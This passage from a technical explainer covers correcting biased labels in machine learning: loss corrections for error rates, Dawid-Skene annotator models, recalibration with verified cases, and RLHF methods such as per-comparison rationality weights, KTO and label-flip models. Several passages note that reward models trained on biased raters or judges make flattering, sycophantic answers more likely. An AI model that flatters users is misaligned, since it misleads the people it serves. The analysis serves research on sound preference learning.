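Of 1,000 patients, 200 need treatment, and 190 of them get the label, along with 240 of the other 800, a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent. The estimated share of patients who need treatment depends heavily on that rate. If the same 430 patients are labelled and the label still catches 95 per cent of those who need treatment, the estimate is 31 per cent when the true false-alarm rate is 20 per cent, but only about 5 per cent when it is 40 per cent.

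Correcting for the wrong error rate also shifts the model's threshold for treatment. If a developer corrects for a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent when the true rate is 20 per cent, the model will treat patients only when their chance of needing treatment is above 57 per cent. Without any correction the threshold would have been 40 per cent, so the correction replaces a bias towards treatment with a slightly smaller bias against it. If the doctors had no action bias and both error rates were 5 per cent, the same correction would move the threshold from the correct 50 per cent to 64 per cent.

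The corrected loss can be negative, like the −0.08 above, and for many networks it has no lower limit. These networks train with a loss that grows without limit as the model becomes confidently wrong. The correction subtracts a multiple of that loss, so a network that memorises its training labels can keep lowering the total without learning anything about patients. *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) therefore states the method for bounded losses. It also treats the two error rates as settings to tune rather than fixed values. A developer would need some correct labels to tune them, since accuracy on the biased labels would tend to favour leaving the bias in.

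*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) avoids negative losses by giving each example a weight, much as propensity weighting does for clicks. The weight is

(chance of this label − chance of getting it by mistake) / ((1 − a − m) × chance of this label)

where the first chance is for patients with the same features, and the second is a for a "treat" label and m for "do not treat". Of 1,000 patients who each have an even chance of needing treatment, doctors with the error rates above would label 625 "treat" and 375 "do not treat". The weights are 0.8 and 1.33, so each kind of label counts as 500 patients.

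Both corrections need the labels' error rates, and *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes this requirement as the bottleneck in practice. The reweighting study estimates the rates from the lowest predicted chance of each label, much as Guerdan and colleagues did for medical costs. Both estimates can be wrong when no patient's need is certain. If even the healthiest patients have a 10 per cent chance of needing treatment, the estimated share of patients in need falls from 20 to 11 per cent.

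A single pair of error rates also cannot describe doctors who overreact only to chest pain. Menon and colleagues derive the corrected loss as a special case of a more general loss that allows different error rates for each patient, but to use the general loss, a developer would have to know every patient's rates.

### Estimating each annotator's error rates

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating annotators' error rates from their disagreements, and later annotator models have built on it. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote. It then calculates each annotator's error rates as if that guess were right, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

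Three doctors, Ames, Bell and Cole, have labelled 20 patients.

| Number of patients | Ames | Bell | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Treat | Treat | Treat |
| 4 | Treat | Treat | Do not treat |
| 1 | Treat | Do not treat | Do not treat |
| 1 | Do not treat | Treat | Do not treat |
| 8 | Do not treat | Do not treat | Do not treat |

By majority vote, the first ten patients need treatment and the other ten don't. Judged against that guess, Ames and Bell each have a miss rate of zero and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Cole has no false alarms but misses four of the first ten patients, a miss rate of 40 per cent.

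The next step recalculates each patient's chance of needing treatment. For the four patients on whom Cole disagrees with the other two, it compares

in need: 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2

not in need: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.005.

The 0.5 is the share of patients in each group, and the other numbers are the chances that Ames, Bell and Cole would give the labels they gave. The chance that these patients need treatment is 0.2/0.205, or about 98 per cent. After more rounds, this estimate settles at 97 per cent, with a miss rate of 39 per cent for Cole and a false-alarm rate of 11 per cent each for Ames and Bell.

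That is a good result if Cole really does overlook illness. The method also ignores a careless annotator who labels everyone "treat". This annotator gives the same label whether or not a patient needs treatment, so the label has no effect on the calculation. In a majority vote, it would count as much as anyone else's.

Now suppose instead that the four disputed patients have chest pain, which alarms Ames and Bell, and that none of the four needs treatment. Cole has then made no mistakes, while Ames and Bell have each raised a false alarm for five of the 14 healthy patients, or 36 per cent. The labels have not changed, so the method still ranks Cole as the worst of the three. A developer who dropped Cole's labels, or used the estimated rates in a corrected loss, would strengthen the bias.

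The method fails because it assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. Under that assumption, two doctors who rarely raise false alarms would hardly ever raise one for the same patient, so the method treats their agreement as almost conclusive. Each further doctor who reacts to chest pain in the same way raises the probability that the method assigns to the wrong answer. The method favours annotators who agree with the group, much as the learnability-based vote in the intensive-care study favoured consistent ones.

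Assigning patients to doctors at random would show that Ames and Bell choose treatment more often than Cole because of differences between the doctors rather than their patients, but it would not show which doctor is right.

### Verified cases

A few patients with known outcomes can settle that. Suppose the hospital follows up two of the four disputed patients and finds that neither needed treatment. The developer fixes those two answers and runs the method again. It now estimates higher false-alarm rates for Ames and Bell, gives their agreement less weight, and lowers the estimated chance that the other two disputed patients need treatment from 97 to 25 per cent. Verifying only one patient would not have been enough, because the estimated chance that each of the other three needed treatment would still have been 81 per cent.

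Checking only disputed cases is efficient when at least one annotator lacks the bias. If Cole also overreacted to chest pain, there would be no disagreement to investigate, and the hospital would have to check a random sample of patients to find the bias. Follow-up can also mislead, because successful treatment can hide the fact that the patient needed it.

The number of verified cases a developer needs depends on how they will be used. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent to within 10 points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 80 patients known to be healthy. Even then, the rate could be anywhere from 20 to 40 per cent, which would put the corrected share of patients in need anywhere from 31 per cent down to 5 per cent. A hospital that wanted only that share would do better to count it directly in the verified sample. With 100 random patients, of whom about 80 would be healthy,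 the direct count has a margin of error of about 8 points. Correcting the loss is worthwhile because it lets a developer use thousands of unverified records to learn how need varies with patients' features.

The second experiment by Epping and colleagues tested whether verified cases could correct a bias that real annotators shared. It used the same blood-cell images on a crowdsourcing app for medical data, with 175 participants. Most of those who gave an occupation worked or studied in health care, and they tended to see blast cells that were not there. The researchers suggest that this is because medicine usually treats a false alarm as less serious than a miss. The app already included images with known answers to score participants, so the researchers could use those images for recalibration. One group answered yes or no, and the other gave probabilities.

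| Labels | Correct, other cells | Correct, blast cells | Correct, all images | Network's accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of yes-or-no answers | 78.0% | 98.3% | 88.2% | 89.7% |
| Average of stated chances | 76.7% | 100% | 88.3% | 89.2% |
| Average of recalibrated chances | 94.0% | 99.3% | 96.7% | 96.0% |

The majority vote used about 62 answers per image and still labelled 22 per cent of the harmless cells as blasts. Recalibration reduced that to 6 per cent with almost no increase in missed blasts. The error rate of the networks trained on the labels fell from about 10 per cent to 4. Networks trained on five recalibrated judgements per image were 89.5 per cent accurate, about the same as those trained on all 62 yes-or-no answers.

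Participants had judged an average of 111 images with known answers, but ten or fewer per person would have produced nearly all of the improvement in the labels. In the first experiment, six were enough. Six answers give a poor estimate of one person's bias, but they can be enough because the developer averages dozens of these estimates, which cancels most of their errors and leaves a correction for the bias people share.

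Recalibration succeeded where majority voting failed because the annotators, though they leaned towards "blast", were less sure of it when the cell was harmless. Lowering all their estimates therefore moved many of the harmless cells below 50 per cent. But recalibration uses only the stated chance. If a doctor says 70 per cent both for a chest-pain patient whose true chance is 20 per cent and for another patient whose true chance is 70 per cent, any single curve will give the two the same corrected chance. The developer would have to suspect that chest pain was triggering the bias, then fit a separate curve for patients who have it.

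The known answers were also the judgements of three pathologists, not outcomes. The pathologists had classified every image independently, and the researchers kept only the images on which all three agreed. This removed many of the cells that experts find difficult, and any bias the pathologists shared would have counted as correct.

In both experiments, half of the cells were blasts, far more than a laboratory would normally see. Epping and colleagues point out that people miss targets more often when they are rare, and they have not tested whether recalibration corrects this. The recalibration curve would also need adjusting for the lower share of blasts. If only 5 per cent of cells in practice are blasts and people judge images as before, a judgement that the curve recalibrates to 50 per cent should be 5 per cent. A developer who used the curve unchanged would add a new bias towards "blast"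 to every label.

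## Can reward learning discount judgements that look biased?

A reward model can discount biased judgements only if information beyond the judgements themselves shows which ones are biased. Epping and colleagues got this information from images with known answers, but preferences between chatbot answers seldom have a known right answer. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate whether each choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the reward model relies less on the choices that look biased. The method worked on simulated labels when the language model could recognise the bias, but Horter and colleagues have not tried it on real raters.

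### Why one β cannot correct a bias

Developers usually give the rationality parameter β the same value for every comparison, which treats a bias as additional random error spread evenly over the data.

Suppose raters compare a sound answer with one that appeals to a common bias, and three out of four choose the biased one. The reward gap that best fits this split is (ln 3)/β, so the biased answer scores higher at every positive value of β. With β at 1, it leads by 1.1 points. A developer who suspects that the raters are unreliable might lower β to 0.1, but that widens the lead to 11 points, because such erratic raters would agree three times out of four only if the gap were very large.

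### A separate β for each comparison

Horter and colleagues write D for the estimated chance that the chosen answer reflects a bias, and set

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and a choice with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. While the two answers have equal scores, each comparison pulls on them in proportion to its β. One sound judgement therefore pulls about 18 times as hard as three biased ones together.

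D depends on the rater's answer as well as on the question. In the Linda problem, people read about an outspoken woman who cares about social justice. Most judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who avoids the mistake gets a low D, even though the question leads most people to make it.

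An earlier paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024), also adjusts the choice formula for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match the rater's true values. The resulting preference models gave more weight to factuality. Horter and colleagues object that such methods base the adjustment on the situation and not the response, and so also discount the people who got a difficult question right. When they based β on the question alone, their trained model gave the right answer 9.4 per cent of the time, no better than with a fixed β, because the biased majority still wins if every choice on a question gets the same β. With β based on the chosen answer, the model was right 54.6 per cent of the time.

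### Inside the formula or in front of the loss

Horter and colleagues often call β a weight, but their training settings put it inside the choice formula. The loss for one comparison is

−ln logistic(β × (r(chosen) − r(rejected))).

A true weight w would multiply the loss instead:

−w × ln logistic(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The two versions change the scores equally while the answers are tied, but their effects differ as the scores move apart. A low β means that the rater chooses almost at random, whereas a low w means only that the comparison counts for less. Suppose the judge (the language model that estimates D) cannot tell the four choices apart, and all of them get a value of 0.1. If these values are used as w, they cancel out and the biased answer stays 1.1 points ahead. If they are used as β, the biased answer ends up 11 points ahead, provided training continues until the scores settle.

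If the judge does separate the choices, as in the example with 0.98 and 0.02, the sound answer's reward is 3.6 points higher with β inside the formula and 2.9 points higher with weights. In both versions, a sound choice outweighs three biased ones only if its β or weight is more than three times each of theirs. Using β inside the formula rather than weights therefore affects the size of the reward gap more than its direction, and an undecided judge does more damage with β inside the formula.

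### An experiment with simulated raters

Horter and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions that provoke cognitive biases. The larger set, from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), has 30,000 tests of 30 biases. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping because it is a social bias. The smaller set has 205 questions on eight biases.

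They reduced each question to two answers, the right one and the one the bias suggests. In the main experiment, simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times as often as the right one. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to train Mistral-7B, a small language model. They also varied the proportion of biased labels.

| Biased labels per sound label, larger dataset | Right answers, fixed β = 1 | Right answers, β set by the judge |
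|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, Mistral-7B gave the right answer 42.4 per cent of the time. When biased labels outnumbered sound ones three to one, ordinary training reduced this to almost zero, while the adjusted β raised it to 67.6 per cent. Other fixed values of β and randomly chosen ones did about as badly as β = 1. The result for fixed values follows from the formula, because applying the same β to every comparison cannot reverse the ranking.

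The gain over the untrained model is less impressive than it looks, because guessing between two answers would be right about half the time. With five biased labels per sound one, the method barely beat guessing. A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8 to 60.0 per cent under the three-to-one split. The method did not significantly reduce Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

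The smaller dataset left only 21 questions for testing. The adjusted model was right 49.2 per cent of the time, clearly better than the 9 to 10 per cent with a fixed β. Its lead of about 8 percentage points over the untrained model was not statistically significant. The researchers also tested this model on questions from the larger dataset about anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information. It scored 44.3 per cent against 37.7 per cent for the untrained model, a significant gain but still below the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss.

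### How much depends on the judge

For the larger dataset, the judge was a version of Mistral-7B tuned to follow instructions. It compared the two answers in both orders and estimated which was more biased. It was right for 82.2 per cent of pairs in a validation set.

The trained model did better than one trained with a fixed β only on biases the judge could recognise. On the 21 types of bias where the judge was more than 85 per cent accurate, its share of right answers was more than 80 points higher. On the four types where the judge was less than 55 per cent accurate, the share was at most 1 point higher. The fixed-β model had learned to be wrong nearly every time, so on those four types the method probably left Mistral much worse than before training. Horter and colleagues conclude that a poor judge does no harm, but they base this on the comparison with the fixed-β model.

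For each type of bias, the researchers also checked the judge against known answers to 20 questions and reversed its scores if it was usually wrong. This requires few labels, but it also requires knowing which bias each question tests, and ordinary preference data don't include that information. The researchers also used a validation set to choose k and θ.

With k = 30 and θ = 0.40, the values used for the larger dataset, the judge needs very little confidence to overrule the raters. If it gives the sound answer a D of 0.48 and the biased answer 0.52, their β values are 0.083 and 0.027. The ratio is just above three, so one choice of the sound answer outweighs three choices of the biased one. If the judge leans slightly the wrong way, the biased answer wins by even more than it would have without the judge.

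In the main experiment, every question had the same three-to-one split in favour of the wrong answer, so only the judge provided information that favoured the right one. A developer could have ignored the raters and trained on the judge's choices, about 82 per cent of which would have been right. Horter and colleagues did not test this, so their experiment does not show that combining a judge with biased raters is better than using the judge alone. The combination should be more useful for ordinary chatbot answers, where raters have information about their own needs that the judge lacks.

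A judge may also share the raters' biases. Malberg and colleagues found each of their 30 biases in at least some of the 20 language models they tested. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight biases in 45 models and found behaviour consistent with a bias in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of instances. Horter and colleagues expect models to be better at recognising a bias than at avoiding it. Their figures fit this, since the judge was right far more often than untrained Mistral, although the reversed scores account for part of the difference.

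To test the effect of a worse judge, they added random noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell to 57 per cent. By their measure, the resulting values of β still did more good than harm, but they did not train new models with these values. Random noise is also easier to handle than a bias the judge shares with the raters. A judge as biased towards flattery as the raters would give a flattering answer a low D, and its β would strengthen sycophancy instead of reducing it.

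### The charge of paternalism

Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences that a bias can hide. They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people explicitly chose may be paternalistic. They reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts may serve people well, but that developers should not pass them on to a model whose users may accept its answers with little question.

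This argument works well for the Linda problem, where probability theory settles which answer is right. It is weaker when someone votes for a sympathetic reply after a quarrel, because that vote may not be a mistake. A judge that classifies the vote as biased would lower β whether or not it was a mistake, without the voter's knowledge.

The reply also describes how the researchers intend to use the method, but the formula does not limit it to well-studied errors. A company that applied it to all its preference data would let the judge decide which wishes count, which is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. The company could instead return suspicious comparisons to the raters, explain the possible bias and ask whether they want to change their answer. This would cost more, but it would leave the decision with the people whose preferences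 the model is supposed to learn.

### Weighting clinicians by capability

*Learning from Disagreement* proposes varying β according to who made the choice. An AI system recommends a treatment, and a clinician accepts, modifies or rejects it. The system then sets

β = β₀ + β₁ × capability

where capability is an estimate between 0 and 1 of the clinician's skill in that area of medicine.

The proposal is meant to prevent suppression bias, its term for a system learning to withhold good advice because many clinicians are not equipped to follow it. Its main example is SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs that guidelines recommend for some patients with heart failure. A recently trained nurse practitioner may agree with the recommendation but refer the patient to a cardiologist because he has never started a patient on the drug. If most of his colleagues do the same, a system that treats each rejection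 as a judgement that the advice was bad will learn that the drug is a bad choice. Under the proposal, the system would treat these rejections as evidence about the clinicians' skill and offer them a checklist of laboratory values and a dosing schedule.

Suppose that 35 of 50 clinicians have a capability of 0.2 and reject the drug, while the other 15 have a capability of 1 and accept it. With β₀ and β₁ both at 1, the two groups have a β of 1.2 and 2. If β appeared only in the choice formula, the rejections would have a total influence of 35 × 1.2 = 42 and the acceptances 15 × 2 = 30, so the system would still suppress the advice. But the proposal also uses β as a weight on the loss, which squares its effect. The acceptances then outweigh the rejections by 60 to about 50. With β₁ at 0.5, the rejections would outweigh the acceptances even with β squared, and the proposal gives no method for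 choosing β₀ and β₁.

Capability is even harder to estimate, because the system rates clinicians as capable if its current reward model predicts their decisions well. A clinician who rightly disagrees with the model therefore looks less capable. *Learning from Disagreement* acknowledges this circularity. Its remedy is to check the finished model against patient outcomes and reject it if the actions it prefers are associated with worse ones. That check must account for the hidden influences on treatment that make hospital records hard to interpret. It may also miss cases where the system has wrongly stopped giving some advice, because clinicians can no longer correct the mistake by accepting that advice.

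The proposal has not been tested in published work. Staff at a company called Altitude developed it while running a clinical system. They report that validation is under way but give no results, and the override rates in their examples are illustrative.

### Loss aversion in KTO

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation, which builds a human bias into the training objective instead of trying to remove it from the labels. The method uses a model of how people value outcomes from prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give a loss more weight than an equal gain. In a classic experiment with money, this loss aversion led the median person to weigh losses about 2.25 times as much as equal gains.

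KTO learns from single outputs that people marked as good or bad, so it does not need pairs. It assigns each output a value:

good output: G × logistic(c(u − z))

bad output: B × logistic(c(z − u))

where u is the logarithm of the output's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. The reference point z is an estimate of how far the trained model has moved overall, and c determines how quickly the value levels off. Training raises the total value by making good outputs more probable and bad ones less so. G and B set how much each kind counts, so B above G corresponds to loss aversion.

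By default, however, G and B are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving the good outputs between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, though they suggest giving bad outputs more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic text. When they halved G, so that bad outputs counted twice as much as good ones, the model's score fell from 53.5 to 47.0 on a mathematics test and from 52.6 to 30.5 on difficult reasoning tasks. Replacing the curve, which levels off, with a straight line had a larger effect, cutting the reasoning score to 6.1. KTO's good results therefore do not depend on copying human loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people almost certainly value text differently from gambles.

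A better model of how people value outputs does not show whether they were right to approve of them. If most users mark a flattering answer as good, KTO makes flattery more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that when feedback is contradictory and G equals B, each training step favours the majority's answer.

KTO also gives little weight to labels that conflict strongly with what the model has already learned. With c at 0.1, a "good" label on an output whose u is 50 below the reference point has about 1/38 of the influence it would have if u were at the reference point. This protects the model from occasional labelling mistakes. But once the model has learned a bias that the labellers share, the labels KTO discounts will often be the sound ones.

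### Reversing labels, counting votes and timing choices

A β between 0 and 1 can make a biased label almost irrelevant but cannot turn it into evidence for the other answer. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, allow for this by estimating the chance ε (epsilon) that a rater's recorded choice is the opposite of the true preference. If p is the chance that a rater truly prefers answer A, then

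chance that the record favours A = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

Suppose the records favour A only 25 per cent of the time. If ε is 0.8, p is about 92 per cent, and each recorded vote against A counts as evidence for A. But an ε of 0.2 and a p of about 8 per cent would produce the same records. This is another case of Armstrong and Mindermann's point that reversed preferences can fit the same behaviour.

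Xu and colleagues estimate ε from the answers' lengths, how predictable their wording is, and the rewards the model currently gives them. They use only the averages and absolute differences of these quantities, so ε is the same whichever answer the rater chose. The method could learn that people make more mistakes when comparing long answers, but not that they favour the longer one. Xu and colleagues prove that training recovers the true preferences if the estimates of ε are accurate, and that the estimates converge if the model already predicts the true preferences. Neither proof shows how to meet either condition when raters share a bias.

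Other methods look for labels that disagree with the rest. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats wrong labels as rare outliers, an assumption that fails if most raters share the bias. During training, *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the chance that each label is correct and gives less weight to those that are probably wrong.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate each annotator's reliability in much the same way as Dawid and Skene, and then multiply the loss for each comparison by

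½(tanh(s/λ) + 1)

where s runs from 0 for an even split among reliable annotators to 1 for full agreement, λ is a setting, and tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1 as s/λ grows. The multiplier never falls below one half, so even a tied comparison keeps at least half the influence of a unanimous one. A bias that all the annotators share produces full agreement and gets the largest weight.

Response times could provide information that raters' choices lack. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a model of decision-making in which people accumulate evidence until they reach a threshold, which happens sooner when the reward gap is large. It shows that response times can help a reward model adapt to new kinds of rater when choices alone are not enough. In the decision-making model, a quick choice indicates a strong preference, but it can also be a sign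 of bias. In the film experiment by Agan and colleagues, hurried participants favoured their own group more than unhurried ones did. If the wrong answer to the Linda problem comes to mind first, a reward model that treats speed as strength of preference would give that answer extra weight.
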